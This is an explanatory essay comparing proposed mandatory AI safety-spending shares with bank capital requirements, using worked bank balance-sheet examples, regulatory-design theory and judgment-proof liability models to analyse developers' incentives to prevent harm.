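# Safety spending mandates for AI developers compared with bank capital requirements

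## What a capital requirement and a safety budget share each demand

A bank capital requirement obliges a bank's owners to supply at least a set part of the funding behind its assets, so that losses fall on them before they fall on depositors. A safety share would regulate spending rather than funding, by requiring an AI developer to devote at least a set fraction of its budget or computing power to making its systems safe. Regulators have long experience with capital requirements, but the safety share is still a proposal. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) contains the best-known version, which calls on large technology companies and public funders to give at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use.

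Mehta's *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) makes the most explicit comparison with banking. It proposes that riskier AI deployments "post" larger safety buffers, much as riskier assets require a bank to have more capital. A ratio is appealing because it is a single number that anyone can state and that applies to every firm. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes a share of computing power instead of money. It cites as advantages that such rules are quantitative and verifiable, and that a government could not easily use them to punish one company it disliked.

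But the two percentages measure different things, and it takes a worked example of each to see how different.

### A bank with 10 of equity

Suppose a bank has assets of 100, mostly loans. Depositors supplied 90 of the funding and the owners supplied 10. That 10 is the bank's capital, also called equity, which always equals the value of the bank's assets minus what it owes.

Now borrowers default on loans worth 4, and the bank writes its assets down to 96. It still owes depositors 90, because a deposit is a promise to repay a fixed sum, so the whole loss comes off the owners' stake, which drops to 6. If the loss is 12 instead, the bank has 88 of assets against 90 of deposits. The owners' stake is gone, the bank is insolvent, and the last 2 of the loss falls on depositors or on the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the US agency that guarantees deposits up to a limit.

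| | Before | After a loss of 4 | After a loss of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | 100 | 96 | 88 |
| Owed to depositors | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Equity | 10 | 6 | −2 |

Equity is called loss-absorbing because it can shrink while the people with fixed claims still get paid. *Bank capital and liquidity*, a Bank of England primer by Farag, Harland and Nixon, explains that a bank never has to repay its shareholders' original investment while it is in business, and can usually skip their dividends. In exchange, shareholders generally expect a higher return than lenders.

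Capital is for losses beyond those a bank expects. Banks cover the expected losses through the interest they charge. If a bank lends £1 to each of 100 people and expects five of them not to repay, interest of just over 5 percent on each loan brings back the full £100. Capital covers the further losses if far more borrowers default at once, for example in a recession.

The bank's 10 of equity is part of its funding, and the bank doesn't have to hold that money as cash. The example bank might have lent out all 100, or lent 95 and kept 5 in cash, and its equity would be 10 either way. People often mistake equity for cash reserves. Niskanen Center's *Capital confusion* quotes a financial industry group, the Financial Services Roundtable, as saying that "Every dollar of capital is one less dollar working in the economy", and a news agency describing capital as a rainy day fund. Both statements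 would make sense for cash reserves but are wrong about equity.

A house works the same way. Someone who makes a $30,000 down payment and borrows the rest has not set $30,000 aside; the money is in the house. If the house then loses $20,000 of its value, the mortgage is as large as before and the owner's stake is $10,000. So when a regulator tells the bank to raise its equity from 10 to 12, the bank can sell 2 of new shares and lend out the proceeds. Nothing has to sit idle. (A bank with plenty of equity can still run short of cash if depositors all want their money in the same week. That is a liquidity problem, and regulators have separate rules for it.)

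### Risk weights, minimums and buffers

Regulators count only certain kinds of funding as capital, and they rank them by how well they absorb losses. Common equity tier 1, or CET1, ranks highest. It is mainly common shares plus retained earnings, the profits a bank has kept instead of paying out. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Capital Requirements* (2026), a primer for the US Congress, CET1 comes first because the bank has no obligation to repay it and can write down its value when losses come. Below it are additional tier 1 capital, such as preferred shares with no maturity date, and tier 2 capital, which includes some long-term debt that ranks behind deposits.

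The other half of the ratio is the bank's assets. Dividing 10 by 100 treats a government bond and a loan to a struggling company as equally risky, so most capital rules use risk-weighted assets. The regulator gives each class of asset a weight, and the bank multiplies each holding by its weight and adds up the results. In the United States, Treasury bonds have a weight of 0 percent, claims on other US banks 20 percent, most first mortgages on homes 50 percent and most corporate loans 100 percent. The capital requirement applies to the weighted total, so under a 6 percent requirement, a bank needs $1.20 of capital for $100 of assets with a 20 percent weight (6% × 20% × $100).

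Suppose the example bank's 100 consists of 20 in Treasury bonds, 40 in mortgages and 40 in corporate loans. Its risk-weighted assets are

(20 × 0%) + (40 × 50%) + (40 × 100%) = 60,

and its CET1 ratio, which is CET1 divided by risk-weighted assets, is 10 / 60, or 16.7 percent. If the bank sells its Treasury bonds and lends the 20 to companies, it is no bigger than before, but its risk-weighted assets rise to 80 and its ratio drops to 12.5 percent.

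A US bank needs CET1 of at least 4.5 percent of risk-weighted assets, tier 1 capital of at least 6 percent and total capital of at least 8 percent. These overlap, since CET1 counts towards all three. A capital conservation buffer of 2.5 percent, also in CET1, is added to the minimums. A bank with no capital except common equity, like the one here, therefore needs 10.5 percent to avoid every restriction.

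The minimum and the buffer do different jobs. Baudino, Beissinger and colleagues (2026), in *On the comparison of capital requirements for global systemically important banks*, describe minimums as binding at all times and buffers as something for a bank to use under stress, at a price. The example bank shows how that plays out if all its losses come from corporate loans:

- A loss of 4 leaves equity of 6 against risk-weighted assets of 56. The ratio is 10.7 percent, and the bank is just clear.
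- A loss of 5 takes the ratio to 9.1 percent, which is inside the buffer. Regulators now limit dividends and share buybacks, and they forbid them altogether once 0.625 percentage points or less of the buffer remain.
- A loss of 6 takes it to 7.4 percent, below the 8 percent minimum. The bank may pay no dividends, has 45 days to give the FDIC a plan for restoring its capital, and needs permission to make acquisitions or enter new lines of business.

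At that last step, the bank still has 94 of assets against 90 of deposits, so its deposits are fully covered even though the restrictions are already in force.

For banks with over $100 billion in assets, a stress capital buffer replaces the fixed 2.5 percent. It depends on the losses the Federal Reserve projects for the bank in a hypothetical crisis and is never below 2.5 percent. The eight US banks on the international list of systemically important banks carry a surcharge of between 1 and 4.5 percent, though regulators have proposed changing how they calculate it. US regulators can also raise a countercyclical buffer to 2.5 percent in risky times, but they have always left it at zero. Baudino and colleagues found that average CET1 requirements for the 29 banks on the international list ranged from about 8 percent of risk-weighted assets in some jurisdictions to about 11 percent in others.

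Risk weights can be wrong. Before the 2008 crisis, banks bought highly rated mortgage-backed securities, partly because these had a higher expected return than other assets with the same risk weight, and then suffered unexpectedly large losses on them. The Congressional Research Service explains that, as a backstop, US banks must also meet a leverage ratio, which requires tier 1 capital of at least 4 percent of total assets, without risk weights.

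### A developer with a $9 billion research budget

If an AI developer spends $9 billion a year on research and a rule requires a third of that to go to safety, it must spend at least $3 billion on safety during the year and can spend up to $6 billion on other research. The $3 billion pays for researchers, experiments on expensive chips and testing by outside firms. If the spending is even, the developer spends $250 million on safety every month.

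If one of the developer's models causes a serious accident on September 30, the developer will already have paid $2.25 billion of its safety budget to employees, cloud providers and contractors. It needs the remaining $750 million for safety work from October to December. If it used that money to compensate victims, it would miss its one-third requirement, unless the rule counted compensation as safety spending. Victims can claim against whatever the company owns, which might be a great deal or very little, regardless of the share it spends on safety.

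Safety spending still leaves the developer with the knowledge its researchers gained, the tools they built and the researchers themselves. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models this mathematically. In the model, safety research builds up a stock of knowledge that scales down the hazard (the chance per month of a catastrophe) at every later date, so knowledge gained earlier gives protection for longer. The catastrophe is a permanent loss of human control over AI, which no fund could repair. For harm of that kind, knowledge gained beforehand is worth more than any amount of capital. After an accident that leaves survivors, hospital bills and wrecked businesses, the knowledge may help engineers find the cause and prevent a repeat, but it doesn't compensate the victims.

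Anyone drafting such a rule must also specify the total from which the share is calculated. Gan's reference case gives 50 percent of a developer's computing power to research on stronger models, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to serving customers. Safety therefore receives 5 percent of all computing power but about 9 percent of research computing power (5 out of 55). Its share of the research budget in dollars would be a third figure, because the budget also includes salaries.

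### Where the likeness breaks down

Capital is a stock, measured at a given moment, while safety spending is a flow, measured over a period. Farag and colleagues describe the balance sheet as a snapshot on a given date and the income statement as a record of revenue and expenses over a period. A bank's equity appears on the balance sheet, and the developer's $3 billion appears on the income statement.

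A regulator can check a bank's capital ratio on any day, because the bank must meet its minimum every day. A developer's safety share can be measured only over a period, which the rule must name. Under an annual rule, a developer could spend nothing on safety until November and still comply, if it managed to spend $3 billion before the year ended.

The distinction also makes it misleading to compare one-third directly with 10.5 percent, even though one-third sounds far stricter. The bank's owners still own their 10 and earn a return on it as long as the loans perform, whereas the developer's owners no longer have the $3 billion. Retained profit and safety spending are both flows, but they tend to change equity in opposite directions. A bank that earns a profit of 1 and keeps it raises its equity from 10 to 11. Safety spending is an expense, so unless it displaces other spending, it lowers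 the developer's profit and therefore the equity that could absorb a loss.

The denominators also respond differently to risk. When the example bank swapped Treasury bonds for corporate loans, its risk-weighted assets rose from 60 to 80, and the capital it needed at 10.5 percent rose from 6.3 to 8.4, although the bank had not grown. The developer's requirement changes only with its spending. If it builds a far more dangerous model for the same $9 billion, it must still spend $3 billion on safety. If it cuts research to $6 billion while selling that model to ten times as many customers, the requirement falls to $2 billion.

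Spending is only a rough guide to risk, though the most capable models do tend to cost the most to develop. A fixed share also grows with the total. In Gan's scenario, computing power doubles every six months, so a developer that keeps to a constant 5 percent share doubles its safety computing at the same rate. The closest banking equivalent to a spending-based requirement is the leverage ratio, whose denominator also isn't adjusted for risk, and bank regulators prefer to use it as a backstop rather than as the main constraint.

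Mehta tries to fix the denominator by scoring each deployment. The score multiplies the computing power used to train the model by a factor from 0 to 1 for how autonomously it can act, and by another for how many systems and users it could affect. A higher score calls for a larger buffer. Mehta concedes that the analogy has limits, including that AI capability has no accounting identity to audit. A bank's assets must equal its liabilities plus its capital, and an auditor can check each item, but nothing comparable ties a score for autonomy to anything else. The numerator is the harder problem. The larger buffer consists of more budget, more time and more independent audits, which translate into controls such as limits on what the model can reach and how fast the developer can deploy it. These controls may well make an accident less likely, but none of them is money that remains available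 after one.

A loss changes the bank's ratio but not the developer's. The loss of 4 lowered the bank's ratio from 16.7 percent to 10.7 percent, and a loss of 5 would have triggered limits on its dividends until it rebuilt its buffer. The developer spent $3 billion out of $9 billion on safety, and that share is still one-third after an accident. Even if its model has just done $5 billion of damage, the developer must still spend on safety only a third of whatever it next chooses to spend on research.

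## Deciding what kind of rule each one is

Regulators of food plants, pipelines and chemical works have long had to choose between telling a firm what to do and telling it what to achieve. The way they classify their rules also helps to classify the capital ratio and the safety share. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, developed a scheme with two distinctions. A committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science and engineering, adopted it in a 2018 report on industries where accidents are rare but severe, and explained it in the chapter *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*.

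### Means or ends, one cause or the whole problem

A rule can command means, by requiring a firm to take or avoid some action, or ends, by requiring it to reach or avoid some outcome. Separately, a rule can be micro, dealing with one cause of the harm, or macro, directing the firm's attention to the harm as a whole. US car regulation has both micro and macro rules. Brakes, lights and stability each have their own standards because each is one factor in crashes. For fuel economy, regulators set an average that a carmaker's whole fleet must achieve, and the company decides how much of the improvement comes from lighter bodies, smaller engines or better aerodynamics.

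Together the two distinctions give four types of rule. Micro-means rules are usually called prescriptive, such as a requirement that a factory put up a hazard warning sign in certain colours. An inspector can check the sign quickly, and the firm knows exactly what to do. Such rules work when firms are similar and the regulator already knows the remedy. When firms differ, a sign that prevents injuries in one factory may do nothing in the next, and the rule gives neither factory a reason to look for something better.

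Under a micro-ends rule, a building's owner might have to show that everyone inside can get out within a set time. The owner could comply by widening the stairs, adding exits or reducing the number of occupants. The regulator needs a way to test the result reliably and at a tolerable cost. Coglianese (2019), in *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*, warns of "teaching to the test" even when such a test exists. For example, a building might empty on time in a rehearsed drill but not in a fire at night.

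The best-known macro-means rule is a food safety rule, hazard analysis and critical control points, which *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) describes. A US meat plant must chart its production process, identify what could go wrong at each stage and find the points where it can control those hazards. It sets its own limit for each point and writes down how it will monitor the limit and what it will do after a breach. Government inspectors can read the plan and the records and take samples, but the plant doesn't need their approval in advance. Such rules suit problems whose causes vary from firm to firm. They fail when the plan exists only on paper, which is most likely when the regulator has no staff who can tell a good plan from a bad one. Massachusetts requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to plan reductions but not to carry out the plans.

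Macro-ends rules forbid the harm or attach a penalty to it. For example, US employers must keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious injury, and offshore operators are liable for oil spills. These rules are a useful backstop, but on their own they may prevent too little harm, since the penalty comes afterwards and a firm may expect bankruptcy to limit what it pays.

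Three plainer terms describe most of these rules. An input standard sets what a firm must use or spend, regardless of the results. This includes micro-means rules like the one on warning signs. A process standard requires a firm to analyse its risks and plan for them, as the meat plant must. A performance standard sets a measurable result, such as the evacuation time, and lets the firm choose the method.

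Anyone drafting an AI rule should be wary of the label "performance-based". Regulators often apply it to process standards, which, like performance standards, leave firms a lot of freedom. The National Academies' *Summary Assessment* rejects that usage. A firm can satisfy a process standard without achieving any particular level of safety.

### The safety share fixes how much, but not what

The safety share is an input standard. A developer complies by devoting the required money or computing power to safety, regardless of the results. But it is looser than most input standards, such as a rule specifying which steel to use in a pipeline, because a one-third share sets only a quantity and lets the developer decide how to use it.

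The micro-macro distinction fits the spending share less neatly. The share looks macro because it covers safety as a whole. But macro-means rules work by making managers study their own risks, and a developer could spend the required share without studying anything. In its broad form, the share is perhaps best described as a macro-means rule that lacks this requirement. It would become micro-means if a drafter narrowed the category, say to research on detecting deception by models.

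This looseness has advantages. A rule that named a technique would be out of date as soon as developers found a better one, and it might be wrong from the start. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) give the example of a ban on racial variables in AI models. A model could still discriminate through zip codes, which correlate with race, and the ban might prevent its developer from finding and fixing the problem. A spending share avoids that kind of mistake because it contains no technical judgment.

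For the same reason, a regulator learns little from a firm's compliance with a bare safety share. If a regulator requires a valve because it has evidence that the valve prevents leaks, an inspector who finds the valve in place learns something about leaks. Performance and process standards give firms more freedom, but in exchange the regulator checks a result or a plan. A bare safety share also gives firms that freedom, but the regulator checks only their accounts.

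A regulator can assess a result by measuring an input if the input predicts the result closely enough. Coglianese and Lazer give the example of carbon dioxide, where a regulator doesn't need a detector in every chimney because it can project emissions from the inputs. They count this as a way of assessing outputs. A safety share would deserve the same treatment if $3 billion of safety research lowered the chance of a catastrophe by a known amount, but no such conversion rate exists for AI. Gan's model includes one only as an assumption, and two developers that each spend $3 billion could get very different amounts of safety.

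Replacing the mandate with a tax would not help either. Settle and Weisbrod (1977), in *Governmentally-Imposed Standards*, showed that a regulator can convert a standard into an equivalent tax, or the reverse, by matching the tax to the expected fine for a violation. They concluded that the economic objection to standards is really an objection to input standards. A tax on developers that spend less than a third on safety would therefore also be an input rule, as would a tax credit for safety research. Both would leave the link between spending and safety as uncertain as before.

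### The capital ratio as a performance standard and as an input

There is a good case for calling the capital ratio a performance standard, because the regulator sets a measurable condition without telling the bank whom to lend to, and the bank can comply in several ways. After its loss of 5, the example bank had equity of 5 and risk-weighted assets of 55, a ratio of 9.1 percent. To get back to 10.5 percent, it could raise about 0.8 of equity, either by selling new shares or by earning and keeping profit, and put the money into Treasury bonds. Or it could swap about 7.4 of corporate loans for Treasury bonds, which would cut its risk-weighted assets to 47.6. These options matter to the classification because, as Coglianese points out, an ends rule that firms can satisfy in only one way is no more flexible than a means rule.

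The opposite case is that bank equity is only a means to what the public wants, which is safe deposits and banks that keep lending in a recession. On that view, a rule about how a bank funds itself resembles a rule about which steel goes into a pipeline. Regulators also specify the inputs closely, by deciding which instruments count as capital and what weight each class of asset receives. Karacadag and Taylor (2000), in *The New Capital Adequacy Framework*, distinguish "rules-based" capital regulation, which applies a standard formula to every bank, from "process-oriented" regulation, which assesses how each bank manages its own risks. They place the 1988 Basel Accord, the international agreement behind the 8 percent minimum, mainly on the rules-based side.

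For comparison with a safety share, a capital requirement should be read as a performance standard. Most performance standards set a target short of the final goal. A limit on sulphur dioxide is a means to healthier lungs, and a short evacuation time is a means to surviving a fire. The National Academies still class both as ends, because the firm must deliver a condition and may choose how. The capital ratio is a micro-ends rule in the same sense. It also has an unusually firm link to the safety of deposits, which the public cares about, because the link is arithmetic if the assets are worth what the bank reports.

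A capital requirement is better read as an input rule when judging whether a bank is safe overall, because capital is only one ingredient of safety. Karacadag and Taylor name asset quality, loan valuation and the recognition of losses as essential complements. Before the financial crisis of 1997–98, many Asian banking systems counted as adequately or well capitalised by their Basel ratios, but those ratios badly misrepresented their solvency. Even with honest accounts, a bank with a 12 percent ratio comfortably passes an 8 percent test, though its particular risks might call for 15 or 20 percent.

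The committee responsible for the Accord anticipated some of this. It intended supervisors to examine each bank's risk management and to demand more than 8 percent where the bank's situation warranted it. George Blunden, its first chairman, had earlier called a capital ratio "a yardstick, not a categorical imperative". In practice, most supervisors treated 8 percent as the only test. They had both a performance standard and a process standard, but they neglected the process standard and took false comfort from the number. A safety share would invite the same neglect, and there would be much less basis for its number.

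### When process standards suit, and whether frontier AI qualifies

Coglianese and Lazer divide a firm's work into planning, acting and producing outputs, which include harm to other people as well as goods for sale. A process standard applies to the planning, a technology rule to the acting and a performance standard to the outputs. They argue that a regulator should choose among the three based on what it can easily find out.

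A performance standard is workable if the regulator can measure the harmful output or something closely correlated with it. A technology rule is workable if firms have similar operations and stable technology, because one remedy will suit nearly all of them for years. If neither condition holds, there is a strong theoretical case for a process standard, since firms generally know better than the government how their own operations cause harm. Meat inspection, for example, met neither condition. Inspectors used to look at and smell carcasses, which is a poor way to detect bacteria, and the industry kept changing its production methods.

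Frontier AI fairly clearly meets the condition that results are hard to observe. A regulator can measure some things, such as how often a model gives dangerous instructions in a test. Coglianese and Crum accept performance tests for narrow uses like AI-assisted braking, where regulators can use the same test as for any other braking system. They expect more difficulty with general-purpose models, because people use them for so many things. Catastrophes are also too rare for a regulator to measure safety by counting them. Near misses are more common, but the National Academies' committee cautioned that such data may not track major accidents closely enough to support an enforceable requirement.

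It is less obvious whether frontier developers are varied enough. Coglianese and Crum stress the diversity of AI, but their examples range from self-driving cars to social media feeds and hiring software. Frontier developers are a much smaller group, and they train broadly similar models on similar chips. At any given moment, a regulator might well be able to name a precaution that all of them should take, but a safeguard that works on this year's models may not work on next year's. Coglianese and Lazer count an industry as homogeneous only if its technology is also stable over time, and frontier AI technology is not.

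So frontier AI fits the profile for a process standard, perhaps with a few technology rules for precautions that last. But Coglianese and Lazer argue that the benefits of such a standard depend on whether the regulator can get firms to take public goals seriously in their plans and then carry the plans out. Bank regulation illustrates the difficulty. In 1996 regulators began to let banks use their own models to calculate capital for market risk, the risk of losses from changes in market prices. According to Karacadag and Taylor, regulators then multiplied the banks' results by three, because a bank's own calculation leaves out the cost its failure would impose on everyone else. An AI developer deciding how much risk is acceptable would probably also give too little weight to harm to others, but a regulator couldn't correct for this with a multiplier because a safety plan contains no single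 number to multiply.

When the regulator can neither measure the result nor name the remedy, a process standard makes use of what the firm knows. A safety share is tempting because it seems to suit the same conditions. But it draws on the developer's knowledge only if the rule also requires the developer to explain what it is buying and which risks the purchases should reduce.

### How far economists prefer performance standards

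Montgomery, McLaughlin and colleagues (2019) note in *Performance Standards vs. Design Standards* that economists and regulators typically prefer performance standards to design rules. The main reason is cost. A firm that only has to reach a result will look for the cheapest way to do it, which it can't do if it has to install a particular device. By that reasoning, a safety share would be a poor idea, but the preference depends on assumptions, several of which are doubtful for AI.

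*Input versus output incentive schemes* (Maskin and Riley, 1984) gave economics its name for the general question of whether to base incentives on what someone puts in or on what comes out. Later work found several situations in which controlling an input has advantages.

Marino (1995), in *Are safety and environmental performance standards optimal regulatory instruments?*, published in the *Journal of Regulatory Economics*, showed that performance standards are generally not optimal if the firm's product market is imperfectly competitive and its safety measures affect the cost of producing each extra unit. A plausible explanation is that a firm with market power already sells too little at too high a price. If its chosen safety method raises the cost of each unit, it will sell even less, so the method that is best for the firm may not be best for society. Both conditions could easily hold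 for frontier AI, where a few developers compete and some safeguards, unlike research done before release, add to the cost of every answer. One example is having a second model check each response.

Another is unequal information. *Regulation of Performance Standards versus Equipment Specification with Asymmetric Information* (Marino, 1998) considers a firm that knows its safety technology better than the regulator does. Under conditions Marino considers reasonable, specifying the equipment is more efficient than setting a performance standard, even though the firm's better knowledge is the usual argument for letting it choose. Goodhue and Simon found something similar outside regulation in *Input Control and Information Asymmetry*. When production uses labour and one other input, the party who commissions the work earns more by controlling the other input.

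The regulator may also be unable to see the result. Montero (2005), in *Pollution markets with imperfectly observed emissions*, compared tradable pollution permits with uniform standards when a regulator can observe each firm's abatement technology but not its emissions or output. In some cases the standards led to lower emissions and did more good overall than the permits.

Hueth and Melkonyan (2003), in *Performance, Process, and Design Standards in Environmental Regulation*, combined several of these problems in one model. A firm chooses a technology and then spends an amount *a* on operating it carefully. The chance of harm, π(*a*), falls as *a* rises. If the harm would cost society *D*, then for a given technology the regulator wants the firm to minimise

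*a* + π(*a*) × *D*.

The firm instead minimises *a* + π(*a*) × (*d* + *w*), where *d* is its own loss from the accident and *w* is the penalty. If the regulator can measure the harm cheaply and set *w* so that *d* + *w* equals *D*, a performance standard is enough. But *d* + *w* can't exceed the firm's wealth, so this method falls short when the potential harm is greater than that. It can then be better to specify the technology, monitor the firm's conduct, or combine either with penalties. Specifying the technology makes most sense if the regulator knows nearly as much about it as the firm does.

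One option in the model looks a lot like a safety share. The firm picks its own technology, and the regulator observes and enforces *a*, a dollar amount. (Hueth and Melkonyan call this a process standard, although the regulator monitors the firm's conduct, not a plan.) This option can be efficient, but the model assumes that every extra dollar of *a* makes harm less likely and that the firm can't misreport its technology. A safety share would need both assumptions to hold in practice. Even in the model, the firm picks the technology that benefits it privately, which for an AI developer might mean safety work that also makes its product more popular.

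These results favour control over specific equipment or over inputs whose use the regulator can observe. A share of a research budget is neither, so none of this shows that a fixed spending share beats a performance standard. There is also little empirical evidence. Bennear, in *The Performance of Regulatory Performance Standards*, knew of no systematic study that compared uniform performance standards with means-based rules for the same problem.

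The practical differences for someone choosing a rule are what the regulator must be able to observe and what it learns when a firm complies.

| Type of rule | What the regulator must be able to observe | What compliance proves |
|---|---|---|
| Input standard that names a technology, such as a valve | Whether the firm has installed the valve and maintains it | The valve is in place, which helps if the regulator chose well |
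| Input standard that fixes an amount, such as the safety share | Total spending or computing use, and which part of it is really for safety | The developer put the required share into activities that count as safety |
| Process standard, such as a food safety plan | The quality of the firm's analysis and whether its staff follow the plan | The firm has studied its risks and has procedures for them |
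| Performance standard, such as an evacuation time | The result, or a reliable proxy for it | The building met the target under the conditions of the test |
| Capital ratio, a performance standard for absorbing losses | What the bank's assets are worth, how risky they are and what the bank owes | If the reported values are right, the owners can absorb losses up to the amount of equity |
| Liability or a general duty | Harm after it has happened, and who caused it | No harm has come to light so far |

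## How each rule changes the incentive to prevent harm

A company with assets of $100 billion loses the same amount whether it causes $100 billion of harm or $1 trillion. Economists call such a company judgment-proof because it has too few assets to pay for the harm it might cause, which gives it too little reason to prevent that harm. A capital requirement addresses this by making owners risk more of their own money. A safety share instead requires the company to spend on safety, without changing how much its owners have at risk.

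### How much care a company takes when it cannot pay

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out the basic theory, and Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, applied it to rules that demand a minimum of assets. A party with assets *y* does something that might cause harm *h*. It chooses a level of care *x*, measured by what the care costs. More care lowers the probability of harm, *p*(*x*), but each extra unit helps less than the one before. As in Hueth and Melkonyan's model, society wants the party to minimise the cost of care plus the expected harm:

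*x* + *p*(*x*) × *h*.

Suppose the law makes the party pay for any harm it causes, however careful it was. A party whose assets fall short of the harm can still pay only *y*, so it minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*) × min(*y*, *h*),

where min(*y*, *h*) means the smaller of the two.

Suppose an AI developer's model might cause $1,000 billion of harm, and the chance of an accident is *p*(*x*) = 0.1 × e^(−*x*), an illustrative function in which *x* is the developer's spending on care in billions of dollars. With no spending, the chance is 10 percent, and each additional $1 billion cuts the remaining chance by about 63 percent.

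Spending on care is socially optimal when the last dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm. That happens when 100 × e^(−*x*) = 1, which gives *x* = 4.6. A developer with assets of 100 stops at *x* = 2.3, where 10 × e^(−*x*) = 1.

| Developer's assets | Care it chooses | Chance of an accident | Total cost the developer counts | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10% | 1.0 | 100 |
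| 100 | 2.3 | 1% | 3.3 | 12.3 |
| 500 | 3.9 | 0.2% | 4.9 | 5.9 |
| 1,000 or more | 4.6 | 0.1% | 5.6 | 5.6 |

The developer with 100 spends half of what it should, and an accident is ten times as likely. It also makes a second mistake, shown in the last two columns. It will go ahead with a project worth 8 because it counts a cost of only 3.3, even though the project costs society 12.3. Shavell's 1986 example is an electric utility with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. The utility may build the plant when it shouldn't, and may then also spend too little on safety.

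Shavell treats care as effort, which doesn't reduce a party's assets, but companies mostly pay for care with money. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), which applies his theory to frontier AI, notes the economist Randolph Beard's point that limited assets can subsidize spending on care, because a company that goes bankrupt would have lost that money anyway. At a 1 percent chance of an accident, each dollar of care effectively costs the developer 99 cents. But spending on care also leaves the developer with less to lose. In this example, the two effects almost cancel out, and the developer with assets of 100 spends 2.29 instead of 2.30. The subsidy matters more when accidents are likely.

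The result also depends on the liability rule. Under a negligence rule, the developer pays only if it took less than the proper level of care, so it can avoid liability by spending 4.6. This is worthwhile for any developer with assets above about 370, so the developer with 500 would take full care, while the one with 100 would still spend 2.3. A negligence rule therefore reduces the problem, but it requires a court to work out afterwards how careful the developer was.

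### What an asset requirement does

Suppose a regulator bars every developer with assets below 500. The developer with 100 must stop. If its project was worth 8, society gains 4.3, but if it was worth 20, society loses 7.7. The developer with 500 continues and still spends 3.9 on safety. In Shavell's 2005 model, an asset requirement works only by keeping out the parties with the worst incentives, including some whose projects were worth having. It doesn't make the remaining parties more careful.

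A rule makes a developer more careful only if it brings in more of the owners' money. *How Liable Should a Lender Be?* (Pitchford 1995) studies a firm in which this happens, and *Environmental Protection, Producer Insolvency and Lender Liability* (Boyer and Laffont 1995) explains why. The owners' incentive to take care is the difference between what the firm is worth to them without an accident and what it is worth to them after one, and extra equity increases that difference. If the owners of the developer with 100 add 400, they will want to spend 3.9 on care instead of 2.3, which lowers the chance of an accident from 1 percent to 0.2 percent.

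Borrowing the 400 would not have the same effect, because the developer would owe it back and the owners' stake would still be 100. Pitchford found that making lenders liable for a firm's accidents can make accidents more frequent. Lenders charge more to cover their risk, and the firm pays that charge when no accident happens, so the owner gains less by avoiding one. In Pitchford's model, the most efficient policy was to make lenders partly liable or to set an equivalent minimum for the owner's equity. This is a good reason for an AI rule modelled on bank capital to specify equity instead of total assets.

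Pitchford's result depends on how much the owners have to invest. Boyer and Laffont object that the model takes the owner's wealth as given, when hazardous industries may attract owners with little to lose. They cite Ringleb and Wiggins, who found that changes in US liability law in the 1970s led to a significant increase in small corporations in hazardous industries. Shavell notes that firms can shield assets from liability. An AI developer could try this by moving its most dangerous work into a subsidiary with few assets, so an equity requirement would have to apply to whichever company does that work.

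In Shavell's model, the best asset requirement is always lower than the full harm. A developer with assets of 990, just short of the full harm, would take almost exactly the right level of care and pursue almost exactly the right projects. Excluding it would prevent hardly any bad projects and would stop some good ones. The case for exclusion gets stronger as assets fall. If developers can raise more capital, the best requirement goes up, because a good project no longer has to stop when its developer falls short. But the best requirement stays below the full harm as long as raising capital costs something.

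*Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals* (Kim and Koh, 2019) changes one assumption and reaches a different answer. In its model, care reduces the size of an accident but not its probability. An emergency plan that limits the damage from a misused AI model is an example. Suppose the chance of an accident is fixed at 1 percent, and spending 2 on care reduces the harm from 1,000 to 100. A developer with assets of 200 could pay for the smaller accident in full. Yet it would take no care, because care would save it only 100 if an accident happened, and a 1 percent chance of saving 100 is worth 1, less than the 2 it would spend. Care is worthwhile only for developers with assets of at least 300. The best asset requirement can therefore be higher than 100, the harm that a careful developer would cause. If careless developers would do enough damage, it can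 be best to exclude all of them.

*Minimum Asset Requirements* (Shavell, 2002) found that asset requirements can be useful when a firm's victims are strangers but are generally undesirable when the victims are its customers. Customers who can see that a firm couldn't compensate them will pay less for its product or refuse to buy it. AI developers could harm both groups. A company that buys a faulty chatbot is a customer and can negotiate a lower price, but a hospital that criminals attack with the help of an AI model may never have dealt with the developer.

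A regulator can also let developers meet the requirement with liability insurance. In Shavell's 2005 model, this works better than requiring assets alone if insurers can observe care. In that case, a developer that has assets of 100 and needs 500 in assets and insurance combined would spend 3.9 on care, the same as if it owned all 500, because each precaution lowers its premium. If insurers can't observe care, the premium is the same whatever the developer does. The developer then takes less care than it would without insurance, because paying the premium leaves it with less of its own money to lose.

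### What a spending floor does

Shavell assumes that the state can observe a party's assets but not its care, which makes an asset requirement attractive. If a regulator could observe care, it would require a care level of 4.6 directly. A spending mandate depends on the regulator being able to observe care, which Shavell assumes it can't do.

A spending floor is a minimum dollar amount, and a safety share becomes one once the developer's total budget is known. Suppose a regulator sets a floor of 4.6 for the developer with 100. If every dollar works as the formula assumes, the chance of an accident falls from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, the best outcome in the table, without anyone having to raise capital. But if only half the money makes the model safer, effective care is 2.3 and the chance stays at 1 percent, even though the developer has spent twice as much.

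Owners with more to lose have more reason to spend a mandatory safety budget well. Suppose some projects count as safety work but mainly help the developer's business, and each dollar spent on them is worth a dollar to the developer. The developer with assets of 100 would put 2.3 into real precautions, the same amount as without the rule, and another 2.3 into these projects. If each dollar spent on the projects were worth only 50 cents to the developer, it would put 3.0 into real precautions, and the chance of an accident would be 0.5 percent. A developer with assets of 500 would put 3.9 into real precautions even if the projects returned their full cost.

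A spending floor doesn't fully correct the decision to go ahead with a project. Shavell argued in 1986 that a firm subject only to safety regulation still doesn't pay for the harm it is expected to cause. If all 4.6 of the spending works, the developer with 100 counts a cost of 4.7, and the cost to society is 5.6. The difference is small because an accident has become unlikely. If half the spending is wasted, the developer counts a cost of 5.6, and the cost to society is 14.6.

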